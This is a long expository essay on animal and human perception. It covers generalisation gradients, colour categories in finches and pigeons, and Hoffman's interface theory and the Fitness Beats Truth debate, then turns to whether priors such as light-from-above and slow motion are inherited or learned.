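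The two theories differ over asymmetry. In Shepard's space, the distance between two stimuli is the same in both directions, but mistaking one stimulus for another can be worse in one direction. Sims reanalysed an experiment in which people earned money for identifying tones by their loudness. The costs he inferred from their answers were asymmetric when overestimates were penalised more than underestimates, but not when the penalties were equal. If efficient coding is right, the consequences of errors can shape the similarity space itself, as well as the threshold for acting. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it recorded only people's answers. They may have heard the tones the same way in both conditions and answered more cautiously when overestimates were expensive.

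Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, thinks that both theories assume more than they need. He assumes only that adding a constant to the perceptual scale leaves the pattern of generalisation unchanged, except for a constant multiplier. He correctly proves that all exponential curves, and only exponential curves, have this property. The assumption is therefore mathematically equivalent to the law, and anyone who doubts that gradients are exponential has the same reason to doubt the assumption. It also needs more justification than a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because a scale of dissimilarity has a natural zero, where the two stimuli are identical.

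Some gradients are not exponential, and according to Frank, these often follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. An exponential curve has a sharp point at the training stimulus, while a Gaussian has a rounded top. If both curves start at 100% and fall to 50% at distance 1, the exponential is at 93% at distance 0.1, when the Gaussian is still above 99%. At distance 2 the exponential is higher, at 25% compared with 6% for the Gaussian.

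Frank derives the Gaussian as a special case, for perceived differences that combine several interchangeable dimensions. Noise could also round off the top of an exponential curve, since an animal that is unsure exactly where a stimulus lies in its space will treat very close neighbours almost identically. Because both explanations are available, it is difficult to refute the law from the shape of a single curve. The looser claim that generalisation falls steadily with distance on a suitable scale has held up well.

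### The same law in different spaces

Two animals can both follow Shepard's law and still disagree about almost every particular case, because the law doesn't specify which things are close together. Suppose a bird judges berries mainly by colour, a small mammal judges them mainly by smell, and generalisation halves with each unit of distance for both. A musty red berry makes each of them ill. In the bird's space, a sweet red berry might lie one unit from that berry and a musty green berry four units away. The bird then extends its bad experience to the sweet red berry with a probability of 50% and to the musty green one with a probability of about 6%. The distances are reversed for the mammal, so its probabilities are reversed too.

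Spaces can also differ in how their dimensions combine. Shepard found that human data fit one of two rules. For some pairs of dimensions, such as the size and tilt of a shape, the differences add up, so two shapes that differ by 3 units in one and 4 in the other are 7 units apart. For others, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, the distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, so two colours with those same differences are 5 units apart.

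Honeybees can see ultraviolet light, which people cannot, but they see deep red poorly. A bee's eye has three types of colour receptor, most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green light, whereas the three human types cover roughly blue to red. In the 1920s the German zoologist Alfred Kühn trained bees to associate food with particular wavelengths of light, and found that they could learn ultraviolet as a distinct colour. Two petals that look the same yellow to a person can look different to a bee if only one reflects ultraviolet.

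The bees show that two species can differ in which stimuli they can group together at all. But we can't tell from a bee's receptors alone how similar two colours look to it, or where it divides one category of colour from another. It is also risky to infer the selection pressure behind a trait from its present use. Bees use ultraviolet markings to find nectar, but the biologist Lars Chittka argued in 1996 that their ancestors probably had the same receptors before there were any flowers, in which case the flowers adapted to the eyes.

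### Colour categories

A similarity space can be smooth or have borders. People often see a larger difference between two colours on opposite sides of a border, such as the one between blue and green, than between two equally spaced colours on the same side. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* notes that many experiments have found this effect for larger colour differences, but that it is absent for the smallest differences people can detect. If the effect came entirely from colour words, other animals would not show it.

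In 2018, Eleanor Caves and colleagues tested whether zebra finches divide a continuous range of colours into categories. Male zebra finches have beaks that range from orange to red, and females judge males partly by this colour. The researchers divided the range into eight steps and taught females that food lay under two-coloured discs but not under single-coloured ones, so a bird that turned over a disc had probably noticed two colours on it. Females were much better at telling two colours apart when the colours lay on opposite sides of a border between the fifth and sixth steps than when they were equally far apart on the same side.

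The finch experiment is good evidence that an animal without words can divide a continuous range of colours into categories. That conclusion depends on the steps between colours looking equal to a finch, which the researchers had to calculate from a model of finch vision. The experiment also doesn't show that mate choice created the boundary between categories. The same group later reported a boundary in the blue-green range, which zebra finches don't use as a signal.

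Learning could also create a border. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a simple network that received 20 stimuli arranged in a line. It learned ten responses in turn, each to the same five neighbouring stimuli, and then an eleventh response to just one of the five. The new response generalised less across the edges of the old group than it otherwise would have, because the repeated training had increased the effective distance between stimuli on either side of those edges. An adult finch has presumably seen many beaks, so it may have learned its border in a similar way.

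Evidence on whether other species have stable colour categories is mixed. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes an early experiment in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples and then had to match colours they had not seen in training. The wavelengths at which they switched from one sample to another stayed nearly the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with different training colours. Chicks, goldfish and some primates also appear to have stable borders between colours. In a more recent experiment, however, monkeys showed no shared categories. People did show categories on the same task, but these did not match those found in a large survey of colour naming. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore depend on the method.

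In *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli*, two jackdaws had to remember a colour from a set of 64 and pick it out later. Their answers clustered around certain colours, which were similar for both birds. The birds may share a set of colour categories, but according to the paper, the way a particular screen renders colours could produce a similar pattern.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

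A category such as "person" is more complex than a border in a range of colours. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons slides of everyday scenes and rewarded them for pecking only when a slide contained a person. Some slides showed a group and others only part of one person, and the people varied in clothing, posture and distance. The pigeons became highly accurate within a few sessions of 80 slides each, and could sort slides they had not seen before. Pigeons in later experiments of this kind have typically needed 5 to 30 sessions.

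The pigeons succeeded with new slides, so they could not have just memorised each picture. Their success also shows that pigeons can learn a category that no single wavelength, shape or size defines, even though their eyes and ancestry differ greatly from those of the people who chose it. A pigeon's similarity space must be rich enough to separate photographs with people in them from photographs without.

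But the pigeons may have sorted the slides without a concept of a person, by using a mixture of cues that usually appear when a person does, such as patches of skin colour and the outlines of limbs. A bird using such cues might sort nearly every slide correctly and still expect the same things of a human being as of a shop dummy. The experimenters also chose the category and trained the birds to use it by rewarding them with food, so the result shows which groupings a pigeon can learn but not which it would make without training. Untrained behaviour, such as the separate alarm calls that some monkeys give for leopards, eagles and snakes, is better evidence of the groupings animals make on their own.

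## Does natural selection favour true perception or useful perception?

Pigeons, bees and finches have senses that serve them well, but those senses may not show them the world as it is. Whether they do affects how far we should expect different minds to agree. Quine thought that selection fits an animal's sense of similarity to the regularities of nature. If selection instead fits perception to each animal's needs, species with different needs could differ widely in which things they see as alike.

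A perception is *veridical* if the world is as the perception represents it. Many vision scientists assume that selection favours veridical perception, since an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit is unlikely to leave many offspring. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators argue instead that selection usually drives veridical perception to extinction.

### The frog and the pools

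*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains Hoffman's reasoning with a frog whose eggs die in water that is too fresh or too salty. Suppose there are eight pools, from nearly fresh (1) to very salty (8), and the frog can see only four colours. The colour it sees could depend on how salty a pool is or on how well its eggs would survive there. The survival rates in this example are invented.

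| Saltiness of pool | Eggs that hatch | Colour if the frog tracks amount | Colour if the frog tracks value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | red | red |
| 2 | 30% | red | yellow |
| 3 | 60% | yellow | green |
| 4 | 90% | yellow | blue |
| 5 | 90% | green | blue |
| 6 | 60% | green | green |
| 7 | 30% | blue | yellow |
| 8 | 10% | blue | red |

A frog that tracks value can look for a blue pool, where 90% of its eggs will hatch. A frog that tracks amount can do no better than a yellow or green pool, where 75% will hatch on average. The value frog therefore has six surviving offspring for every five that the amount frog has, although it cannot tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

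Suppose a newt shares the frog's pools, but its eggs do best in the freshest water and worse with every step up in salt. If selection tunes both species to value, pools 1 and 8 will look identical to the frog and as different as possible to the newt. If both species track the amount of salt instead, they will have the same similarity space and differ only in which pools they prefer. Real needs differ at least this much. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) notes that the same eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala and poison a hungry person.

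The psychologist John Hummel objected that the amount frog loses only because the borders between its colours are in the wrong places. If one colour covered pools 4 and 5, the frog could find the best pools and its colours would still follow the order of saltiness. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that moving the borders makes the colours a worse guide to the exact amount of salt, so the frog would give up some truth for fitness. That is correct if veridical means "as informative as possible about the amount". But *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* requires only that veridical perception preserve the structure of the world, such as the order from less to more, and Hummel's frog does this. Hummel's frog would still lose slightly to the value frog when neither of the best pools was available.

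The psychologist Barton Anderson raised another objection, which Dalla Riva recounts in *Between Interface and Truth*. He argued that an animal whose perception tracks only value can tell that a level is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low. A value frog in a red pool near a river mouth would not know whether to move upstream or towards the sea. It could try one direction and turn back if the colours got worse, but an amount frog would know at once. Anderson concluded that animals which correct such imbalances during their lives need perception that tracks amounts, with a separate preference for intermediate amounts.

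### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

The best-known formal argument for Hoffman's position compares two ways of choosing between options, such as territories or foods. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, assume that each state of the world produces a sensory state in the animal, and that several states of the world can produce the same one. Each state of the world also has a payoff in fitness. Both strategies use the same senses, the same priors and the same payoffs:

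- The *Truth* strategy finds the most probable cause of each sensory state, looks up the payoff of that cause, and chooses the option whose probable cause has the highest payoff.
- The *Fitness-only* strategy considers every possible cause of each sensory state, averages their payoffs in proportion to their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average.

An example from the paper, retold here with smells, shows how the strategies come apart. Of the food in a forest, 1/7 is a rich kind worth 20 units of fitness, 3/7 is worth 4 units and 3/7 is worth 3. Food worth 4 smells sweet three quarters of the time and sour otherwise. The other two kinds smell sweet a quarter of the time and sour otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are:

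| Smell | Worth 20 | Worth 4 | Worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Sour | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

Sweet food is most likely the kind worth 4 units, and sour food is most likely the kind worth 3. The Truth strategy therefore chooses sweet food and gets 5 units on average, while the Fitness-only strategy chooses sour food and gets 6.6.

The theorem generalises this result. One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent and better against at least one, in which case it eventually takes over a very large population. According to the theorem, if there are *n* sensory states, and one considers all possible payoffs and priors, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

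(n − 3) ÷ (n − 1)

This is 1/3 for four sensory states, 1/2 for five and 98% for 101.

Part of the theorem is true by definition, because no strategy can have a higher average payoff than one that always picks the highest average payoff available. The rest depends on how often the two strategies choose differently. The proof calculates the chance that they make the same choice as 2/(n − 1), dividing the *n* ways to agree by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of territories. But that total includes only pairs of different territories, so it leaves out the cases where the strategies agree. If the two choices were independent and evenly spread, they would coincide with probability 1/n, and the theorem's bound would still hold.

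But the choices are not independent, because both strategies use the same payoffs and priors. If each sensory state has only one possible cause, for example, the average payoff is the payoff of that cause, so the strategies always agree. The bound is plausible only where each sensory state has many possible causes and the payoff of the most likely one is a poor estimate of the average.

A more basic problem is that the Truth strategy discards most of the information in its Bayesian calculation. The calculation gives sour food a 20% chance of being the rich kind, but the strategy then treats that chance as zero. Fitness-only uses these same probabilities and chooses sour food. An animal that kept all the probabilities would do the same, and its picture of the world would be more accurate than the Truth strategy's. The theorem therefore gives a good reason not to act on a single best guess,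 much as an animal may do well to flee from a predator that is probably absent. It does not show that accurate information about the world reduces fitness.

Prakash and his co-authors would partly accept this. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) describes what follows if perception infers states of the objective world. They adopted that assumption so that the two strategies could compete on equal terms, but they reject it themselves.

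### The interface theory

Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, but the file inside the computer is neither blue nor rectangular. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash argue that something in the world likewise causes a person to see a lion but almost certainly doesn't resemble one. The theory holds that people still have good reason to flee a charging lion, but that shapes, colours and even space and time belong to a human interface and are the wrong terms for describing the world itself.

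This goes far beyond the frog example, which assumes that salt, water and pools exist. The theory also seems to undermine itself, because evolutionary biology is about organisms and resources in space and time. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that the argument needs only the abstract core of evolution (variation, selection and retention), which involves no claims about organisms or DNA. But the paper also cites measured facts, such as the narrow range of oxygen levels people can survive, to show that real payoffs often peak at intermediate levels. Without such facts, the argument rests on counting possible payoffs.

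There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign one of four payoffs to each of eight pools. In only 326 of these, about 1 in 200, payoffs either never fall or never rise as salt increases. The proportion approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoffs grow. The paper proves similar results for three other kinds of structure, including the one that describes rotations, and concludes that selection almost surely makes perception of all four non-veridical.

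This treats every assignment of payoffs as equally probable, the assumption behind Wolpert's no free lunch theorem. Under it, you can't infer anything about pool 5 from knowing that eggs thrive in pool 4. Berke and colleagues note that perceiving saltiness would then be useless, and that a sense exists only because similar amounts tend to have similar payoffs. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* defends the assumption as the only unbiased one and questions whether anyone could justify another. I think biology justifies another, since a tiny change in salt usually has a tiny effect on an egg. An interface theorist could reply that this relies on facts about salt and eggs, but the oxygen example relies on the same kind of facts. Smooth payoffs alone don't make perception veridical, though, since the frog's payoffs are smooth and the value frog still wins.

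### What a percept represents

Other critics question how interface theory uses "veridical". Berke and colleagues list the philosopher Jonathan Cohen among those who think the theory mischaracterises the term. A common form of the objection is that one can't tell whether a percept is veridical without knowing what it represents. If the value frog's blue means "good for eggs", then blue is correct every time. A comment on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, applies this point to Hoffman's simulations, arguing that they pit a veridical representation of payoffs against a veridical representation of resources in a game designed to make the two differ.

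*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* replies that an error-correcting code can detect a corrupted message without knowing what the message means. But such a code works because its designers decided beforehand which messages count as valid. In the frog's case, someone still has to choose whether to check the colours against salt or against hatching. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash also deny that perception represents fitness accurately, because an animal's perception only has to be slightly better tuned than its competitors' to be favoured by selection. That answers the claim that perception records payoffs perfectly, but perception can still be about payoffs even if it records them imperfectly.

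For comparing minds, the difference between the two frogs matters more than the disagreement over the word "veridical". Even if both frogs have veridical perception, they group the pools differently, and only the amount frog's grouping would suit a newt. We need to explain when selection produces a grouping that many different animals could use.

### One set of senses, many goals

Berke and colleagues then suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. The value frog can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, because it sees both as red. A frog that could see only whether water was very fresh would find food easily but couldn't pick a good pool for its eggs. The amount frog can do both reasonably well.

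The frog could avoid this conflict if the pools looked a different colour to it whenever it was hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, which suggests that beliefs and goals have little effect on what people see. Some experiments seem to show otherwise. In one, hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when researchers gave them another explanation for the backpacks. Whether goals alter perception is still controversial, so Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on the view that goals don't.

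To test the argument, they ran evolutionary simulations modelled on Hoffman's own:

1. The world contained 11 amounts of a resource, and each of 1,000 simulated animals saw every amount as either red or green.
2. In each of 100 rounds, an animal chose among 2 to 11 amounts. It knew the payoffs for its current goal, so it picked the colour with the higher average payoff.
3. Animals left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Each of an offspring's 11 colour assignments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.
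4. This continued for 1,500 generations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of nine numbers of goals, from 1 to 2,000.

The researchers counted perception as veridical if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. Only about 1% of the possible colour schemes meet this condition. The researchers excluded goals whose payoffs only rose or only fell with the amount, since those would have automatically favoured veridical perception.

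With one goal, a veridical scheme became the most common one in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. This rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. In the simulations with 2,000 goals, 82% of all the animals divided the amounts as evenly as possible, into a group of five and a group of six.

An animal may not need hundreds of goals for veridical perception to win. Another set of simulations used only two goals and varied how much their payoffs overlapped. When the payoffs were almost identical, veridical perception won about 10% of the time. It won 91% of the time at roughly 50% overlap, and always won at roughly 10% overlap. The variety of goals therefore matters as well as their number.

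Different goals have little in common except that similar amounts have similar payoffs, so a perceptual scheme that groups neighbouring amounts works tolerably for nearly all of them, though it is rarely perfect. A scheme that groups the smallest amounts with the largest suits a goal whose payoff peaks in the middle, but fails for most others.

These perceivers are very simple. Under the winning scheme, an animal perceives only whether there is more or less than about half the maximum amount, so its perception is true only in a limited sense. The number of goals is also hard to translate into the life of a real animal, because each simulated generation had 100 rounds and therefore at most 100 different goals. In the condition with 2,000 goals, most of the variety came from changes between generations. The simulation also can't refute the claim that order itself belongs to the human interface,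 because the researchers built an ordered world into it.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had already considered the problem of many goals in their replies to critics. They said that a separate representation for each goal would take a lot of resources, while a single one for all of them would fit each goal less well. They expected evolution to produce a compromise in which similar goals share a representation. On their view, human perception is broadly useful because it is adequately tuned to many kinds of fitness, rather than to truth.

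The simulations fit the first half of that sentence well, but they weaken the contrast in the second. Nothing in them rewards truth directly, yet perception tuned to enough different goals still preserves the order of the world. Hoffman could still be right that this is a by-product, but that makes no difference when comparing minds, as long as the by-product is reliable.

### Which distinctions survive

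Dalla Riva gives a mathematical account of why more goals help. He assumes that an animal has one fixed set of percepts for all its goals and must estimate, from its percept, what an option is worth for the current goal. Merging two states of the world into one percept has a cost that depends on

σ² = the average, over all goals, of (payoff of one state − payoff of the other)²

Goals that are frequent or important count for more in the average. For egg-laying alone, pools 1 and 8 both have a payoff of 10, so σ² is zero and the frog loses nothing by seeing them as the same. If finding larvae matters equally, and pool 1 has a larvae payoff of 90 and pool 8 has one of zero, then σ² is (0² + 90²) ÷ 2 = 4,050, and the frog loses a lot by seeing the pools as the same.

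Dalla Riva proves that if an animal has enough percepts, the best arrangement assigns different percepts to any two states that its goals distinguish. The arrangement can merge other states without making the animal do worse at any goal. This gives Hoffman's result for an animal with one goal and Berke and colleagues' result for an animal with many. An animal with too few percepts should use them for the distinctions that matter most. A bird of prey, for example, should prioritise fine differences in movement over fine differences in the texture of still objects.

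The proof assumes that an animal is penalised for every error in estimating a payoff. An animal that only has to choose the best pool might safely confuse two bad ones. The proof concerns which things an animal can tell apart, not which ones look similar to it. A frog that saw the eight pools as eight unrelated colours in a random order would still satisfy it. Two species with the same goals should therefore make the same distinctions, but this alone doesn't give them the same similarity space. The two-colour simulations favour grouping neighbours because those animals had too few colours to tell everything apart.

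### Changing environments

A single goal whose payoffs change can have the same effect as many goals. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, imagine sparrows that eat worms. If the worms evolve to be smaller, a sparrow needs more of them. A sparrow that perceives the size and number of worms can adjust, but one whose perception tracks the old payoffs will keep looking for the old number.

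The same thing can happen to the frogs. Suppose a new parasite moves the best salinity up by two steps, so that 90% of eggs now hatch in pools 6 and 7, 60% in pools 5 and 8, 30% in pool 4, 10% in pool 3 and none in pools 1 and 2. Suppose also that both frogs learn which of their colours is now best. The amount frog can still reach 75% by choosing green or blue. The value frog's best colour is green, which covers pools 3 and 6 and gives only 50%. It can't get back to its old 90% until its eyes evolve.

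Angelucci and colleagues also describe a model with two resources that rise and fall at slightly different times. A species tuned to the initial payoffs does better at first, but one that roughly tracks both resources overtakes it. They call the model limited in scope. Its result depends on payoffs changing faster than perception can evolve, and on the changes following a pattern animals can use.

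Hoffman, Singh and Prakash see no reason why an interface should adapt more slowly than veridical perception. The theorem paper adds that its result holds at every moment, because the payoffs at that moment are the same for both strategies. But the theorem assumes that organisms using either strategy also know the current payoffs. The value frog's senses have merged pools that it now needs to tell apart, and knowing the new payoffs doesn't separate them. Hoffman's reply would succeed if perception could change within a lifetime to suit new payoffs, or if it changed with every goal.

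### Specialists and generalists

Whether selection favours true or useful perception depends mainly on how many different goals a perceptual system has to serve before it can change. A system that serves one stable goal should evolve to treat things that are equally good for that goal as the same, while one that serves many conflicting goals should evolve to preserve more of the world's structure, up to the limit of what it can distinguish.

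Specialists should therefore have senses that work well in their usual surroundings and fail oddly outside them. The male jewel beetle, one of Hoffman's examples, tries to mate with dimpled, glossy brown beer bottles, and keeps trying until it dies. Its way of recognising females was presumably good enough when nothing else around it was dimpled, glossy and brown. Berke and colleagues suggest that interface theory may describe the perception of a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for a ball of dung. People may want a branch for firewood, a weapon, a splint or a walking stick, so Berke and colleagues expect human vision to be highly veridical.

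Generalists should also resemble one another more than specialists do. Specialists with different needs may differ considerably in which things they treat as the same, as the frog and the newt do when both track value. But two generalists from separate lineages would both have reasons to represent size, distance and solidity separately, even if they shared few goals.

The prediction applies to each perceptual system, however, not to the animal as a whole. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals could devote a dimension to each goal, and each of those dimensions could then be an interface. A generalist may therefore have some senses that track the world and others that track value. In people, taste may be closer to an interface than vision, because it mainly helps them decide what to swallow.

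Most of the support for this argument comes from proofs and simulations. A direct test would compare related species that use the same sense for different numbers of goals. If the argument is right, species that use the sense for fewer goals should more often confuse things that differ physically but are equally valuable to them.

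## Assumptions about the physical world: inherited or learned

An animal may assume that light comes from above because natural selection favored that prior in its ancestors, or because it learned the prior from its own experience. When the surroundings change, a lineage may need many generations to lose an inherited assumption about the physical world, while an individual can replace a learned one within its lifetime.

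### Tests for innateness

Researchers have four main ways to find out where an assumption came from, and each can mislead:

- **Altered rearing.** They raise an animal in surroundings where the assumption is false. If it survives, the animal didn't learn it there. If it disappears, the animal may normally learn it, or an inherited mechanism may need ordinary surroundings to develop.
- **Newborns.** They test an animal before it has had any relevant experience. But some experience happens before birth, and some inherited traits, such as beards, appear years later.
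- **Retraining.** They try to change the assumption in adults. Success shows that adults can revise it, which they might do whether they had inherited it or learned it.
- **Comparison across species.** Two species may share an assumption because they share an ancestor, or because every individual learns it from the same world.

The word "innate" adds to the difficulty because it has several meanings. Colombo (2017) separates three in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*. A trait may be called innate because it develops in the same way across many environments, because no theory in cognitive science can explain how it is acquired, or because only natural selection can explain how it is acquired. A prior could be innate in one of these senses but not the others.

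According to *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, inherited priors should be typical of a species and have a strong genetic basis, and they may also appear in related species. For assumptions about the physical world, being typical of a species is weak evidence that they are inherited, because nearly everyone grows up with the same sun and gravity and could learn the same assumptions.

### How selection could set a prior

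Geisler and Diehl offer a formal account of how an accurate prior could evolve. It combines a "maximum-fitness" ideal observer, which measures success by survival and reproduction, with a version of natural selection written in the terms of Bayesian decision theory. In outline, an inherited variant affects how an animal responds to each stimulus, and those responses affect how many offspring it leaves. The variant's average success is then

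the sum, over all states of the world, of (how often the state occurs × the success of the variant's responses in that state)

The frequencies in this sum are the real ones, whatever the animal believes, so selection tends to favour animals that act as if they knew those frequencies.

Suppose that light comes from above 90% of the time, and that three birds inherit different priors for it: 60%, 90% and 99%. With no other evidence, all three act as if the light were above, so selection favors none of them. Then they see a faint shadow that is five times as likely with light from below as with light from above. Their probabilities for light from above become 23%, 64% and 95%. The first bird now acts as if the light were below and is usually wrong, since the correct probability is 64%. If the shadow is clearer, and twenty times as likely with light from below, the probabilities are 7%, 31% and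 83%. In this case the third bird is usually wrong, because it still acts as if the light were above. The bird whose prior matches the real frequency makes the fewest mistakes overall.

Simulations of evolving populations are consistent with this reasoning. When fitness depended on accurate estimates, inherited priors became accurate over the generations. Animals with such priors tended to outcompete animals that used no prior, though their advantage was smallest when the evidence was clear.

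Both the example and the simulations reward accuracy, but real selection may not always do so. Hoffman and Singh (2012) quote Geisler and Diehl's view that estimates nearer the truth are generally more useful, which Hoffman's arguments about fitness are meant to undermine. If one mistake is much more harmful than another, selection could distort the prior, or it could leave the prior accurate and shift the response threshold.

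Even an accurate assumption need not be inherited if each animal can learn it. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) uses mathematical analysis and simulated learners to compare fixed and learned behaviour. Fixed behaviour is best when the relevant features of the environment are the same for every individual, or when learning would help but would take too much of the animal's life. A chick has to find its own food within days of hatching, while a child can depend on adults for years, so the same assumption might well be inherited in chickens and learned in people.

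### Light from above

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Most people see a bump because they assume the light comes from above, though slightly to one side. *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children* found that children assumed a light about 13 degrees to the left of vertical, with no significant difference between autistic and typical children.

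In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger raised chicks in cages lit from below. If chicks learn where light comes from, these should have learned that it comes from below. Colombo reports that they still behaved as though it came from above. This is good evidence that chickens inherit the assumption that light comes from above, at least in the sense that it develops in surroundings that contradict it.

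People are more flexible. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, had adults judge whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents. During training, the adults could also touch the shapes, and what they felt matched light shifted 30 degrees to one side, according to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*. Afterwards, the light direction they assumed had moved significantly towards that side. The change carried over to a different task, judging which of two sides of an object was the lighter shade, so they had not just memorised answers about bumps and dents.

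The assumption is also easy to override. Colombo describes an experiment by Yaniv Morgenstern and colleagues in which shadows that people could barely see outweighed it. He concludes from this that the assumption is not innate in people if "innate" means rigid. That seems right, but an inherited starting value could be as easy to change as a learned one, so retraining adults doesn't show whether the assumption was inherited or learned.

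Studies of children are more relevant to the origin of the assumption about light. In one that Colombo cites, 4- to 12-year-olds judged a shaded ring. The younger children relied more on an assumption that objects bulge outwards, and the assumption about light became more influential only later. The researchers proposed that this happens because light has no constant direction relative to a baby's body until the child can walk. The delay fits learning well, although an inherited trait could also mature slowly.

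Work can apparently also weaken the assumption that light comes from above. Some experts in aerial photography spend years looking at images in which the light comes from below the line of sight. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* found that such experts had a weaker bias towards light from above than novices did, and that a few had the opposite bias. The groups were small and the difference was only just statistically significant. The difference may also arise because people with a weak bias are more likely to take up the work or stay in it.

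Comparing species doesn't give a simple answer. According to *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, chimpanzees seem to assume that light comes from the side. Turning a shaded figure by 90 degrees weakens the impression of depth for people and strengthens it for chimpanzees. Both species live under the same sun, so the direction of sunlight alone can't explain the difference. The direction of light relative to the head may be what matters, and that depends on how an animal holds itself and moves.

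The assumption that light comes from above fits life on a planet's surface, where most light comes from the sky. It would also suit an animal a few hundred metres down in the ocean, where the remaining daylight comes from above. Below about 1,000 metres there is effectively no sunlight, and most light comes from living things, which can be in any direction, so an animal there would have no reason to favour light from above. A mind formed only by text could learn that people say the sun is overhead, but it would have no shaded images to interpret.

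### Slow motion

When a long straight edge moves behind a small hole, an observer can see only how fast it moves at right angles to itself. Movement along its length is invisible, so many combinations of speed and direction look the same. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, proposed that people resolve such ambiguities by assuming that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

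Their model has two assumptions. Measurements of local movement are noisy, and the prior for speed is a bell-shaped curve whose peak is at zero. For a pattern that moves along one line, the model's estimate simplifies to

estimated speed = true speed × C ÷ (C + k)

where C measures how sharply brightness varies across the image, and k is the ratio of the variance of the noise to the variance of the prior. If C is 16 and k is 4, the pattern seems to move at 80% of its true speed. Halving the contrast halves every difference in brightness. Since C adds up the squares of these differences, it falls to 4, and the pattern now seems to move at only 50% of its true speed. The prior matters most when the evidence is weak.

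People do see low-contrast patterns as slower. Weiss and colleagues mention that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The model also explains errors in perceived direction. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move diagonally at low contrast but not at high contrast, whereas a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat. The perceived direction changed gradually with the shape, as the model predicts, and no value of the model's one free parameter would have reversed the pattern.

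Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, worked out the shape of each person's prior from how that person compared speeds. Experience can apparently change this prior. *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* describes research in which people who had seen mostly fast movements came to expect them and perceived later movements differently.

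But people may not have a prior for slow movement. Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for the assumption. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a neural network to judge movement from 64,000 short sequences, made by sliding patches of photographs in eight directions at eight speeds. Every speed was equally common, so the training data gave the network no basis for learning that slow movement was more likely. The network still reproduced many features of motion processing in animal brains.

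Rideaux and Welchman used it to look for other explanations of the illusions, and found that speed and contrast are related in moving natural images. This is probably because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar, so a fast-moving patch passes over a wider range of brightness than a slow one, which makes high contrast evidence of speed. They also tested people, and concluded that knowledge of this link, rather than a prior for slow movement, accounts for the illusions. On their explanation, people have internalised a fact about the structure of images, which could hold even if many things in the world moved fast.

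The two explanations make different predictions for unfamiliar places. In the deep sea, much of what an animal could see is debris sinking at perhaps a millimetre per second, so a prior for slow movement would make sense there. Low contrast might also indicate slowness, depending on what scenes look like in near-darkness. A mind that learned only from text might overestimate how fast things usually move, because writers mention car crashes more often than parked cars, even though parked cars are far more common.

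### Resources in clumps

Berries grow on bushes and bushes grow in thickets, so an animal that finds one berry is probably near others. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett argued in *The hot hand phenomenon as a cognitive adaptation to clumped resources* (2009) that people inherit an expectation of such clumps. They thought this expectation could explain why people see streaks in random sequences, as when basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again.

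To test this, Wilke and Barrett asked American students and Shuar people, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, to predict hits and misses in computer games involving fruit, coin tosses and other resources. The computer generated every sequence at random, but both groups tended to expect streaks in all the games. The tendency was weaker only when the American students predicted coin tosses, which Wilke and Barrett attributed to the students' experience with genuinely random events.

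Tommy Blanchard, Wilke and Benjamin Hayden then tested three rhesus monkeys in 2014 with a gambling task that let the researchers vary how likely each outcome was to match the last. The monkeys chose better when wins came in runs than when wins and losses tended to alternate. This makes it less likely that the expectation of runs comes from human culture, but three captive monkeys are a small sample, and they, like both groups of people, may have learned it from food that came in clumps. Raising animals from birth on evenly scattered food would be a more direct test.

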